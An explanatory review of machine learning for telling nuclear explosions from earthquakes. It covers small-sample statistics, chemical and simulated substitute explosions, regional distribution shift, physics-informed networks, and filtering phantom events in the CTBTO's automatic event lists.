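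If the P wave always arrives at the same point in the training data, a network may learn to rely on that position and fail when the arrival time is a second off. Training on time-shifted copies makes it more tolerant of such errors, but the copies contain the same explosions as before, with the same depths, rock and yields.

Augmentation can make a small dataset look very large. For *Deep Convolutional Autoencoders as Generic Feature Extractors in Seismological Applications* (2021), researchers cut each of 9,728 recordings of chemical explosions ten times, with random starting points, to get 97,280 samples. They cut each of 23,645 earthquake recordings four times to get 94,580, so the two classes were nearly balanced. But the explosion recordings came from only about 50 explosions, so each explosion appears in the training data almost 2,000 times on average.

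### What six out of six proves

Several of the methods in the previous section identified all six North Korean tests. If the tests are independent, a method that identifies a share p of all such tests in the long run has a p⁶ chance of identifying all six. That chance is 53% for p = 0.9 and about 12% for p = 0.7.

The figure of 61% in the previous section comes from setting this chance equal to 5%, which gives the lowest rate still reasonably compatible with six successes:

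p⁶ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61

Six out of six therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the true rate is above about 61%. The method could be nearly perfect, or it could miss more than a third of tests. A single miss would have lowered the bound to 42%. The same calculation gives the number of successes in a row that stronger claims would need:

| Tests identified, with none missed | True rate is above (95% confidence) |
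| --- | --- |
| 6 | 61% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

At North Korea's pace of six tests in 11 years, it would take about a century to reach 59.

Counting recordings instead of tests makes the sample look larger than it is. If 100 stations recorded each test and a model labelled all 600 recordings correctly, the formula would put the true rate above 99.5%. That estimate would be valid only if the recordings were independent, and they aren't, because they all come from six explosions in one mountain range.

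Even 61% is optimistic. The calculation assumes that the next test will resemble the last six, which North Korea apparently did not try to hide. It also assumes that researchers tried each method only once, but they have known about these six tests for years and can adjust a method until it gets them right. If 20 teams each had a method with a true rate of 61%, on average one would identify all six by luck, and that team would be the most likely to publish.

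Evidence is even scarcer for decoupled tests, in which a state explodes the device in an underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves that leave the site. Only a handful of nuclear tests are publicly known to have been even partly decoupled. If a method identified, say, four out of four, its true success rate could still be as low as 47%. Four explosions are also too few to train a neural network to recognise the next one, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

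### Chemical explosions in Nevada

A large chemical explosion is the most natural substitute. Researchers know its exact time, place and size, and they can put instruments a few metres away. It pushes the rock outward in all directions, as a nuclear explosion does, and the waves pass through real, cracked rock. But a chemical charge is far bulkier than a nuclear device of the same yield and burns at a much lower temperature. It also produces no fission products, so researchers studying how radioactive gas escapes have to add their own.

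The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, sponsored ten such explosions at its Nevada site for the Source Physics Experiment. Six were in granite, between 2011 and 2016, and four were in dry alluvium, a much softer material, in 2018 and 2019. One reason for the programme was that some foreign nuclear tests had looked more like earthquakes than earlier explosions did, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Earthquake or underground explosion?* Rob Abbott, the principal investigator at Sandia, said new computer models would have been of little use without experiments to test them against.

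The four alluvium explosions had yields equivalent to about 1, 50, 1 and 10 tonnes of TNT. The team fired all four in the same hole at different depths and recorded them with up to 1,500 sensors. Because the location hardly changed, any differences between the recordings came mainly from the size and depth of the charge, effects that are much harder to isolate in an archive of old tests.

One result showed the risk of relying on a single type of rock. In granite, the team could work out an explosion's size and depth from the sound that reached the air, but in alluvium the sound had no predictive power, and some of the larger explosions produced no detectable infrasound. The soft alluvium may also have caused trouble for seismic methods, since the 2018 chemical explosion that Hoggard's method misclassified was probably part of this series.

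A planned third phase addresses a different weakness in the data. In most datasets the earthquakes and explosions happened in different places, so a model can confuse the effect of the place with the effect of the source. *Simulations and Predictions of the Source Physics Experiments Phase III (RVDC)* describes a plan to set off two chemical explosions at the site of a shallow 1993 earthquake. The waves from both kinds of event would then cross the same rock to the same stations, so any remaining differences would come from the source. Two explosions and one earthquake sequence are too little data to train a classifier, but they can test whether the differences it relies on come from the source.

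### Changing only how the charge is buried

The successor programme, Physics Experiment 1 (PE1), began with atmospheric and electromagnetic experiments. Its first explosion was on 18 October 2023, in a tunnel at the Nevada site. *Physics Experiment 1* (Myers and Foxe, 2024) reports that the explosion was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT and that seismometers at least 250 km away recorded it. The explosive was fully coupled, meaning there was no air gap between it and the rock.

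*A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for a fully decoupled explosion in 2026 and a partly decoupled one in 2027, both with the same charge as the first. The tunnel is in rock similar to that of past nuclear tests at the site, so researchers can compare the new recordings with the old ones. Because the charge is the same and the location nearly so, the three explosions should show how much of a signal depends on how the device is buried.

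PE1 also provides data for radionuclide monitoring. The team placed tracer gases, including a radioactive form of xenon, inside the first charge. The tracers reached boreholes and the tunnel within an hour. Foxe and Morris report in *Series of Chemical Explosive Experiments with Subsurface Noble Gas Transport* that sensors 3.5 km away detected the radioxenon when the team later vented the tunnel air. Few other field measurements exist for models that predict when gas from an underground test will reach the surface.

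On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off another chemical explosion in the same tunnel. Its statement, NNSA (2026), does not use the name PE1, but the place, year and focus on decoupling match the second explosion in the plan. Researchers measured ground motion, infrasound, electromagnetic signals and radioactive tracers. NNSA said it would use the data to validate scientific models and refine detection algorithms.

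The statement gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how much those algorithms will improve. It also had a political purpose, since it referred to a decoupled test that the United States says China carried out in June 2020. China has called that accusation "entirely unfounded", according to the Reuters report *US says it conducted experiment* in The Straits Times (2026).

For machine learning, the experiment's main contribution is probably a well-measured example of something the archives almost entirely lack. But it is only one explosion in one type of rock, so a network trained directly on its recordings would mostly learn about that explosion. Researchers can instead use it to check a physical model of decoupling and then use the model to predict other cases, which is roughly what PE1 was designed for.

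All of these explosions were also small. The largest, at 50 tonnes, had a tenth of the yield that the IMS can now detect anywhere in the world, and the first PE1 explosion had about a thirtieth. Most of the useful recordings therefore come from nearby. EarthScope's *Nuclear explosion monitoring gets new dataset* describes an open collection from the 10-tonne explosion of 2019, with sensors from 10 metres to a little over 250 km away. Such data suit a country with its own instruments close to a suspected test site, but the IMS rarely has a station that close.

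### Simulated explosions

A computer can simulate explosions of any size, in any rock and at any distance. At Sandia, one program simulates the violent motion close to the explosion, and another calculates how the weaker waves travel to simulated seismometers. Researchers then train a neural network on the simulated signals.

One use of simulated explosions is to train a network to tell how a charge was buried. The network receives the frequencies in a signal and classifies the explosive as either in a cavity or packed tightly into the ground. In *Using Deep Learning Models to Characterize Subsurface Physical Parameters* (2024), Harding, Preston and colleagues used 71 simulated explosions and reached 99.9% accuracy. But they shuffled the individual signals before dividing them into training and validation data, so the network may have done little more than recognise explosions it had already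 seen.

The next version, *Exploring deep learning methods for characterizing near-source characteristics of buried explosions*, by Harding, Preston and Eliassi, fixed this. They used 551 simulations and kept all the signals from each one together. They repeated the training five times, setting aside a different fifth of the data each time. When they removed frequencies above 25 hertz, which fade quickly with distance, the networks still did well.

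The team then tested the networks on recordings of real chemical explosions from a series called Blue Canyon Dome and reported success. But in all of these explosions the charge was packed into the ground, so a network that always answered "packed into the ground" would have passed. The test is therefore weak evidence that the networks can recognise a real explosion in a cavity.

These simulations use uniform ground, with no layers, faults or hills. That makes the calculations manageable, but it removes much of what makes real explosions hard to classify. Cracks and uneven ground seem to help real explosions produce S waves, so simulated explosions will tend to have weaker S waves and be easier to classify than real ones.

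Other simulations cover longer distances. *Guided Neural Networks for Emplacement Classification and Events Discrimination* (Solomon, Saikia and colleagues, 2023) uses 48,000 simulated explosion signals for five types of rock, with yields from 10 tonnes to 2 kilotons. Most of the team work at the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign nuclear tests. They added the effects of travelling 100 to 1,200 km and various levels of noise, and built physical laws into the network to limit what it could learn. The simulated signals cover the yields and distances that the chemical explosions leave out. However, the abstract describes tests on synthetic signals, and a network can do well on those by learning the simulator's simplifications.

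The best evidence that networks trained on simulated data can work on real signals comes from infrasound. *Detecting Large Explosions with Machine Learning Models Trained on Synthetic Infrasound Data* generated 28,000 synthetic events by simulating how sound from explosions travels through realistic atmospheres. Its networks distinguished these events from background noise more than 90% of the time. Witsil (2021), presenting the same line of work, reported that a network trained only on simulations also detected real explosions, including some from the US Humming Roadrunner experiments. These were conventional explosions, and telling an explosion from noise is easier than telling it from an earthquake. None of the seismic projects covered here has shown that training on simulations alone works on real recordings of nuclear tests.

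### Seismograms from a generative network

Researchers can also train a network to imitate existing recordings instead of simulating the physics. A generative adversarial network (GAN) does this with two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial seismograms, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Both improve until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference.

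In *Generative Neural Networks in Nuclear Test Monitoring*, Rozhkov, Castillo and Dricker trained GANs on IMS recordings of North Korea's nuclear tests to produce enough artificial explosion seismograms to balance the earthquakes in a training set. The artificial seismograms had frequencies similar to those of the real recordings, but the ones from the simpler GANs were too much alike. Principal component analysis, which breaks the variation in a dataset into separate patterns, showed that the first few patterns accounted for most of the variation in the artificial data.

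As part of their solution, Rozhkov and Castillo's team used octonions, which are numbers with eight parts, so that a single number could hold the readings from eight sensors in a seismic array at one moment. An ordinary network treats each sensor as a separate stream of numbers. Using octonions builds the relationship between the sensors into the network, so it doesn't have to learn that relationship from scarce data. The resulting seismograms were less noisy and more varied.

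A GAN trained on six tests at one site can produce varied synthetic recordings by blending and altering what it found in the real ones. But it has no information about how an explosion would look in salt, in a cavity or at a tenth of the yield, unless someone builds that knowledge in. Rozhkov and colleagues themselves warn that there may be too few real seismograms to generate enough artificial explosions that differ significantly from each other, and they call for more historical recordings.

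They also report a test in which the classifier mistook 58 of 1,320 real signals for noise and nine of 310 noise samples for signals. It therefore classified about 96% of the signals and 97% of the noise correctly. The test did not include earthquakes, so it shows that the artificial signals have something in common with real ones, but not that they help a model tell a bomb from an earthquake.

### From substitutes to real nuclear tests

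The most direct way to judge a substitute would be to train a model only on chemical, simulated or generated explosions, then test it on recordings of real nuclear tests and of earthquakes from the same regions. None of the projects above reports doing this.

Barama, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, tried their nuclear-trained model on the Source Physics Experiment's chemical explosions. That is close to testing whether chemical explosions can replace nuclear ones as training data, but in reverse. Success would mean that chemical explosions have the features the model had learned to associate with nuclear ones. A model trained on chemical explosions could still fail on nuclear tests if it relied on a feature that nuclear tests lack, such as one that appears only in small explosions recorded nearby.

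The repository already has recordings of 1,109 nuclear explosions that could serve as the holdout set for the direct test. A good result would be strong evidence that substitutes work for the kinds of nuclear tests that countries used to carry out, which were often large and almost always coupled. There are too few real recordings of small, decoupled tests to check any model against, so confidence in that case would have to come from the physics behind the simulations and from a few chemical explosions in one Nevada tunnel.

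## What happens in a region the model has never seen?

Most recorded nuclear explosions took place at a handful of test sites, but the next one may happen elsewhere. A model trained mainly on recordings from Nevada and Kazakhstan would have to classify waves that crossed different rock to reach different stations. This kind of mismatch between the training data and the data a model is used on is called a distribution shift. Such shifts are routine in seismology because every recording reflects the place as well as the event.

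### How the place gets into the recording

Seismologists usually describe a recording, at each frequency f, as a product of several effects plus noise:

recording(f) = source(f) × path(f) × site(f) × instrument(f) + noise(f)

A network receives only the recorded signal, which combines the effects of source, path, site and instrument with noise. Only the source term depends on whether the event was an explosion. The path term covers how the waves change on the way to the station, and the site term covers the effect of the ground beneath it, where soft sediment can amplify some frequencies. Each instrument has its own response, and the noise may come from surf, wind or traffic.

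The path alone can change a signal a great deal, because rock absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones. A standard formula gives the share of a wave's strength that survives:

share = e^(−πft/Q)

Here t is the travel time in seconds, and Q is high for rock that absorbs little. These are the shares after 30 seconds in two invented regions:

| Frequency | Region A (Q = 1,000) | Region B (Q = 300) |
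| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hertz | 83% | 53% |
| 10 hertz | 39% | 4% |

Relative to the 2-hertz part of the signal, the 10-hertz part keeps about half its strength in region A but only a twelfth in region B. If strong high frequencies distinguished explosions from earthquakes in region A, a network trained there could misclassify an explosion in region B as an earthquake.

A network may also learn to recognise the place itself. Thorossian (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation*, warns that a model can come to rely on the spectral "fingerprints" of particular stations. This is shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to its cause. The shortcut still works when the test data contain it too, so an ordinary holdout set won't reveal it.

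### Four American regions

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest experiment on this question in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*. They used chemical explosions and earthquakes from four parts of the western United States, all recorded within 250 km. The explosions were small, with magnitudes between 0.6 and 2.3.

| Dataset | Explosions | Explosion recordings | Earthquake recordings | Explosions' share of recordings |
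| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source Physics Experiment, Nevada | 5 | 149 | 2,216 | 6% |
| Bighorn Mountains, Wyoming | 21 | 4,394 | 3,297 | 57% |
| Mount St. Helens, Washington | 23 | 1,652 | 26,751 | 6% |
| Salton Sea, California | 41 | 2,307 | 4,047 | 36% |

To balance the classes, the team took five segments from each earthquake recording and 21 from each explosion recording, with random starting points. This produced roughly 175,000 examples of each class, but all the explosion examples came from only 90 explosions.

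Their model has two branches. One is a convolutional network that reduces 50 seconds of ground motion in three directions to 128 numbers. The other takes a single measurement, the P/S ratio between 10 and 18 hertz. The final layers combine the two and classify the event as an explosion or an earthquake. For comparison, the team also trained each branch on its own.

The researchers first pooled the data from Nevada, Wyoming and Washington and set aside a random 20% for testing. The waveform network and the model that combined it with the P/S ratio both reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.872 for the P/S ratio alone. In this test, the P/S ratio appeared to add no useful information beyond what the network already extracted from the waveform.

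When the team tested the models on the Salton Sea, which was not in the training data, the waveform network did much worse. The P/S ratio alone lost only a little accuracy. The combined model lost a good deal, but it still did better than either branch alone. The team then held out each of the four regions in turn, training every model five times from different random starting weights, and the combined model did best in all four.

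### How much the region alone gives away

With the random split, a program could have scored fairly well just by recognising which region a recording came from. After the extra cuts, about 85% of the Wyoming examples were explosions, compared with a little over 20% of those from Nevada and Washington. A program that labelled everything from Wyoming an explosion and everything else an earthquake would therefore be right about 81% of the time. Its AUC would be about 0.80, not far below the 0.872 of the P/S ratio.

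That program would be useless at the Salton Sea. The calculation doesn't prove that the network used this shortcut, but Kong and colleagues themselves warn that a network may focus on an event's location or timing. A random split can also put recordings of the same explosion, or shifted copies of the same recording, in both the training and test sets.

The team used Grad-CAM, a technique that traces a decision back through the network and produces a heat map of the parts of the recording that mattered most. The results were mostly reassuring. For earthquakes, the network relied mainly on the P and S waves and the time between them, and for nearby explosions it relied more on the P wave. It gave more weight to high frequencies in P waves and low frequencies in S waves.

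One pattern looks more like an accident of the data. As the distance grew, the network relied on lower frequencies in earthquake recordings but not in explosion recordings. Kong and colleagues suspect that this is because the distant earthquakes in their data were larger, while the explosions were about the same size at every distance. That might not be true of data from elsewhere. A heat map can show that a network uses the S wave, but not whether the feature it uses there is typical of earthquakes in general or only of those in Wyoming.

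### Where the P/S ratio helps and where it doesn't

The P/S ratio transfers fairly well because the physics behind it is the same everywhere. Adding it gives a network at least one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on training data from the region. But this only partly solves the problem, since the combined model still lost much of its accuracy.

The ratio is also unavailable for some recordings. Kong and colleagues accepted it only where the signal was more than twice as strong as the noise, and they excluded recordings without a valid ratio. For fainter signals, they suggest using a separate waveform network. A small secret test would probably produce a faint signal from an unfamiliar region, which would then go to the kind of model that lost the most accuracy in their evaluation.

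Even a clear P/S ratio is often wrong at a single station. *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* (Kong, Walter and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the same data, about 35% of explosion recordings had a ratio below 1 and about 10% of earthquake recordings had one above 1. One reason is that a source sends out different mixtures of waves in different directions. Averaging over many stations helps, but a remote region may not have many.

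### Teaching physics through the penalty

The 2024 study tested another way to use the ratio. A network normally learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the right ones. Kong and colleagues added a second penalty for disagreeing with the P/S rule:

total loss = loss against the true label + λ × loss against the P/S label

The P/S label is "explosion" if the P/S ratio is above 1 and "earthquake" otherwise, and λ sets the rule's weight. Such networks are called physics-informed. The network uses the ratio only during training, so it could later classify recordings whose ratio can't be measured.

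With λ = 1, the physics-informed network beat the ordinary waveform network in only one of the four held-out regions, Mount St. Helens. It did about equally well in Wyoming and at the Salton Sea, and worse in Nevada. It did not beat the two-branch model from 2022 in any region.

A short calculation shows what goes wrong. Take an explosion with a P/S ratio of 0.8. The true label pulls the network's explosion score p towards 1, while the P/S label pulls it towards 0. For this recording the loss is

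−log(p) − λ × log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1 the best score is 0.91, so the true label wins. With λ = 1 it is 0.5, and the network gets the lowest loss by being undecided. With λ = 2 it is 0.33, so training pushes the network to call a known explosion an earthquake. About 24% of the recordings contradicted the rule in one direction or the other.

When the team removed those recordings, the physics-informed network beat the ordinary one in all four regions, though only slightly at the Salton Sea. The advantage shrank as they put contradictory recordings back in, and disappeared at about 10% for the Salton Sea and 20% for Nevada. This diagnoses the problem well but doesn't solve it for a new region, because nobody can remove the misleading recordings there without already knowing which events were explosions. The best value of λ also varied between regions, and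 choosing it for a new region would require labelled explosions from that region.

The study also found that simple physics does not always transfer better to a new region. When the waveform network was tested on regions absent from its training data, the P/S ratio alone did better than the network in Wyoming and at Mount St. Helens, but worse in Nevada and at the Salton Sea.

### Building physics into the network

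*An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture* (Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava, 2026) builds the physics into the structure of the network instead. One branch starts with filters that can only select bands of frequencies. Another processes spectrograms with three different time resolutions. A third uses fixed formulas to calculate the total energy of the motion and the ratio of vertical to horizontal energy at each moment. P waves from a nearby blast tend to move the ground up and down, while S waves mostly shake it sideways.

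They trained it on 9,000 recordings from the Pacific Northwest and tested it on 900 others, divided equally between earthquakes, blasts and noise:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Physics built into the network | 97.56% |
| Ordinary network | 95% |
| Physics in the loss | 92% |
| Classic trigger and P/S rule | 45% |

The new design made 22 errors, compared with 45 for the ordinary network, and it confused earthquakes with blasts less than half as often. The P/S rule did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. This was a harsh test of the rule, because it was applied to one station at a time, mostly on earthquakes of magnitude 1 to 2, with a single fixed threshold.

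All 900 test recordings came from the same regional collection as the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how the four methods would rank elsewhere. In the 2022 experiment, the P/S ratio also performed far worse than the network on a random split, but the gap narrowed when both were tested on a new region.

### Nuclear tests from new locations

The experiments so far used chemical explosions. For nuclear tests, the strictest recent evaluation is by Barama and Kong, who reached about 90% accuracy with data divided by source location or test. They held back 1,044 nuclear and 1,000 earthquake recordings. The abstract of a related talk, *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning* (Barama and Kong, 2025), describes a two-branch design like the one from 2022 and an effort to find unusual explosions that could confuse it.

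The added seismological measurements improved the results only slightly, possibly because two of them, the dominant frequency and the fading of the P wave, depend on the rock the waves travel through as well as on the source.

Barama and Kong conclude that their models remain robust for new locations. Testing on new locations is a much better guide than a random split, but a new location isn't necessarily in a new region. Nevada and Semipalatinsk each hosted hundreds of explosions, so a held-out explosion may have taken place a few kilometres from one in the training data, with waves that followed almost the same route to the same station. A stricter evaluation would leave out a whole test site, as the 2023 study did with North Korea, and repeat this for every other site with enough recordings.

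A network could also use the age of the data as a shortcut. Some of the nuclear recordings were originally made on paper or analogue tape. If old recordings were more common among the explosions than among the earthquakes, the network could learn to recognise the recording equipment. It would then look accurate in any test on archived data, whatever the region, but fail on a new explosion recorded by a modern station.

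### A result that changed

Software has to detect an event before anyone can classify it. The classic method averages the signal's strength over a short window and a long window, and triggers when the ratio of the two averages (STA/LTA) passes a threshold. Suppose the windows are half a second and ten seconds, the background is 10 units, and a P wave of 50 units has just filled the short window. The short average is 50, the long average is 12, and the ratio of 4.2 would pass a threshold of 3.5. At a station where both the noise and the signal are five times as strong, the ratio would be the same. The method isn't trained on data from any region, so it works the same way in a new one.

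Abdel Rehem and Arora compared this trigger with four kinds of neural network in *Survey in Deep Learning Approaches for Local to Teleseismic Earthquake Detection*, a poster for the CTBTO's 2025 science conference. They used about 800,000 recordings from around the world, half with seismic waves and half with noise, and kept all events from Japan out of the training data. In one version of the poster, the networks beat the trigger in regions included in the training data but did worse than it in Japan. Abdel Rehem and Arora call this critical for treaty monitoring and suggest that the networks may have learned regional characteristics.

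In what appears to be a later version, Abdel Rehem and Arora report the opposite. They find that the networks performed consistently on Japanese events and still beat the trigger, which they credit to the geographic diversity of the training data. A passage with the old finding remains in the text, and the poster doesn't explain the change. They repeat the newer conclusion in a summary slide, so they presumably stand by it.

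The revised result is plausible. Eos reported on an earlier benchmark in which detection models worked relatively well on datasets they hadn't seen if the distances to the events were similar. In both versions of the poster, well-known networks trained only on nearby earthquakes also did poorly at longer range.

If training on data from many regions is the solution, it is easier to apply to earthquakes than to nuclear tests. Earthquakes occur naturally in many regions, so a detector can train on thousands of them from dozens of countries and then work on data from Japan. A discriminator for nuclear tests also needs explosions from many regions, and these don't exist.

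### New kinds of event

A new region may also have unfamiliar seismic sources. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025) trained networks to sort recordings from the Pacific Northwest into earthquakes, explosions, noise and "surface events" such as rockfalls and avalanches. They split the data so that no event had recordings in both the training and test sets. Their two best networks, which used spectrograms, scored 94% and 92%.

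The team then tested the networks on landslides, avalanches and other surface events from around the world, and on local explosions recorded less than 50 km away. The network with the higher score often mistook the surface events for explosions and the nearby explosions for surface events. It misclassified the nearby explosions even though they were in the Pacific Northwest, its training region, because most of the training explosions had been recorded from farther away.

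Adding examples of both problem cases to the training data improved the results on surface events, but the network still did poorly on nearby explosions, which the original version had handled better. Combining the scores across the whole recording reduced the misclassifications but did not eliminate them. The network with about 71,000 parameters did better on the unfamiliar data than the one with two million, even though it scored lower on data from the training region (92% versus 94%).

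Kharita and colleagues also tested older methods that work from a list of measurements, and the best list included the hour of the day and the day of the week. Including them makes sense for a local earthquake catalogue, since quarries blast during working hours. But they are also a typical shortcut, because they reflect a quarry's schedule rather than the physics of an explosion.

A model can also fail on types of sources it has no class for. *A generalized deep learning model to detect and classify volcano seismicity* (2025) describes a network, trained on data from several volcanoes, that was 87% accurate but misclassified kinds of signals missing from its training data, such as distant earthquakes. Thorossian recommends labeling an event "unknown" when several versions of a model disagree, and passing it to an analyst. This is sensible for treaty monitoring, but it won't catch an error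 that all the versions make because they learned the same shortcut.

### When the region itself changes

A model can also become outdated in the region it was trained on, as stations get new sensors, cities grow around them, and noise changes with the seasons. Thorossian distinguishes three kinds of change, which often happen together. In covariate shift, the signals look different but the link between signal and cause stays the same, as when a station becomes noisier. In prior shift, the mix of events changes, for example during a swarm of earthquakes. In concept drift, the link between signal and cause changes, so the same kind of signal has a different cause.

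Some statistical repairs exist. One gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data:

weight = frequency in the new data / frequency in the training data

Giving more weight to training examples that resemble a new site's signals works only if such examples exist. Another method trains the network to ignore anything that reveals which region a signal came from, but this may also remove information about real physical differences between sources.

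Retraining on local examples is more direct. *Effective U.S. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling*, a conference abstract, notes that classifiers trained in one region typically do not generalize well to others, and that retraining can fix this where a catalogue of local events exists. For a new nuclear test site, that catalogue would contain no nuclear explosions until after the first test.

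### Why a random split can't answer the question

A random split estimates how well a model will do on more data from the same regions, stations and years. More recordings make that estimate more precise, but it still doesn't measure how much performance drops in a new region. Thorossian therefore recommends holding out entire stations, periods and regions. Each held-out region counts as roughly one trial, however many recordings it contains. Kong and colleagues had four such regions, all in the western United States.

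A model can have a good AUC in a new region and still miss most explosions, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that earthquakes score around 0.2 and explosions around 0.6 in the training region, with a threshold of 0.4. If the rock in a new region lowers every score by 0.3, the order stays the same and so does the AUC. But explosions now score around 0.3, below the threshold, so the model misses nearly all of them.

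A monitoring agency can check in advance how often a model raises false alarms in a new region. Almost any region has some earthquakes, and many have mines, so analysts can run the model on known local events and count how many it mistakes for nuclear tests. They can't count how many nuclear tests it would miss, because none have taken place there.

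## How many false alarms does a small error rate produce?

A model that mistakes only 1% of earthquakes for explosions would still raise hundreds of false alarms a year, because the IMS records tens of thousands of earthquakes annually. A more common error occurs earlier, when software groups signals into events for the model to classify. It often combines unrelated signals into a phantom event, one that never happened. Phantom events mainly waste analysts' time, while an earthquake labelled as an explosion could lead to a false accusation.

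### Phantom events

More than half of the events on the IDC's first automatic list are wrong. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) compared 587,407 events from that list, dating from October 2013 to November 2023, with the bulletin analysts later produced. They found that 41.63% had a single match in the bulletin, meaning an event within 5 degrees and 60 seconds that shared detections at two or more stations. The other 58% include some cases where the software merged two real events into one.

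Unrelated detections can match by chance and produce many false events. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) used a week of data in which roughly 120 stations made about 120,000 detections, while analysts found only 832 events. On average, each station made a detection every ten minutes. Suppose that software takes one detection, guesses where and when the event happened, and accepts any detection at another station that falls within a ten-second window. Each of the other 119 stations then has a 1.65% chance of an unrelated detection in its window, so about two will match by chance. Together with the original detection, these are enough to form a false three-station event.

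The software also compares the direction and strength of the signals. But even if only one chance match in ten passes those checks, about 1.7% of the guesses would produce a phantom, or roughly 2,000 a week with one guess per detection. Many of the detections that produce these phantoms are real signals from small events in distant parts of the world, so removing the noise would not solve the problem.

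### Silent stations as evidence

Global Association, the IDC's program from the 1990s, builds events only from stations that detected something, while analysts also look at the stations that didn't. If three distant stations seem to have recorded an earthquake but sensitive stations near the supposed location recorded nothing, there was probably no earthquake.

Cohen's team, from Tel Aviv University and Israel's national data centre, turned this reasoning into a calculation. For each station, a model estimates the probability π that it would detect an event of the proposed size, depth and location. The event's score is then

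score = sum of log(π) over detecting stations + sum of log(1 − π) over silent stations + fit of arrival times and wave strengths

Suppose that three stations recorded nothing, and that each had a 90% chance of detecting the event if it was real. The chance that all three would miss a real event is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. If the event never happened, each might have a 95% chance of recording nothing at the expected time, which gives an 86% chance for all three. The lack of detections therefore multiplies the odds that the event was a false alarm by about 860.

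However, a silent station may be offline. About 12% of the data from the primary seismic stations did not arrive in 2024, according to the CTBTO. If software could not distinguish an offline station from a working one, the factor of 860 would fall to just under 100. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by using records of which stations were active.

The pattern of which stations detected a signal and which did not was much better than arrival times at exposing phantom events. Arrival times fitted the phantoms slightly better than the real events, because the association software had already selected detections whose times agreed.

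### What a filter would throw away

Cohen and colleagues trained several models to separate real events from phantoms and tested them on the 61,658 automatic events from November 2022 to November 2023. Some used logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. Others used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows how each performed when set to keep 95% of the real events. The last column assumes that 41.63% of that year's events were real, the same share as in the whole dataset.

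| Model and information used | AUC | Phantoms removed | Phantoms left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression: magnitude, depth and station counts | 0.865 | 30.2% | 25,100 |
| The same, plus the fit of arrival times and wave strengths | 0.876 | 34.6% | 23,500 |
| The same, plus scores for detecting and silent stations | 0.925 | 59.2% | 14,700 |
| Random forest: which stations were active and which detected the event | 0.931 | 64.2% | 12,900 |
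| The same, plus all of the information above | 0.948 | 71.7% | 10,200 |

On that assumption, the test year had about 25,700 real events and 36,000 phantoms. The best model would remove about 25,800 of the phantoms and shorten the list to about 34,600 events, of which 71% would be real. But it would also discard 5% of the real events, or about 1,300. Most of these would probably be small events that few stations detected, and a secret test would probably be that kind of event.

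On average, the filter removes about 20 phantoms for each real event it loses. That ratio may be acceptable to someone compiling an earthquake catalogue, but it is harder for a treaty monitor to accept, and Cohen and colleagues themselves call missing a valid event "much more costly". It would be safer to rank the list and have analysts review the low-scoring events last instead of deleting them.

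The third model in the table is less accurate than the best one, but analysts can see the reasons for its decisions. For example, they can tell whether an event scored badly because nearby stations recorded no signal or because the wave strengths didn't fit. The physical scores also help when data are scarce. In a simulation with only 100 training examples, a random forest using raw data had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while logistic regression with the physical scores reached 0.82. With 10,000 examples, the gap narrowed, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.84. The team left location out of the final classifier, partly so that a state could not exploit it.

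These results are measured against the analysts' bulletin, but analysts miss events too. Arora and colleagues compared the bulletin with a national catalogue of 132 events in the continental United States, compiled with many more stations, and found that it contained only 3% of them. Some events that Cohen and colleagues count as phantoms may therefore be real ones that the analysts missed.

### NET-VISA

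A filter can only remove events from a list. NET-VISA, the program that analysts have used since 2018 to find missed events, tries to build a better list in the first place. It looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections and silences together, using Bayes' rule:

probability of events given detections ∝ probability of events × probability of detections given events

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The first term on the right is the prior, which describes what events are likely before looking at the day's data. In the version Arora and colleagues published, the expected rate is 4.6 events an hour and falls tenfold with each added unit of magnitude. The second term describes what each station should record if a particular event happened, including the chance that it detects nothing or picks up something unrelated.

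The program improves one set of events step by step, because it cannot compare every possible set. It starts by treating every detection as either noise or the tail of an earlier signal. Next, it uses the direction and angle of each detected wave to guess where an event might have occurred, and keeps the guesses that explain the most detections. It then reassigns detections between events and tries 100 small random changes to each event's time, place, depth and magnitude, keeping the best. Finally, it deletes any event whose detections are more likely to be noise or tails of other signals.

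In the test week, the older program found 69.7% of the analysts' 832 events and NET-VISA found 88.5%. NET-VISA missed about 96 events, compared with about 252 for the older program, a drop of roughly 60%, without producing more phantom events. For events of magnitude 3 to 4, the older program found 66.5% and NET-VISA found 88%. *Fine-Scale Event Location and Error Analysis in NET-VISA* reports about 60% fewer missed events in every yearly evaluation since 2012.

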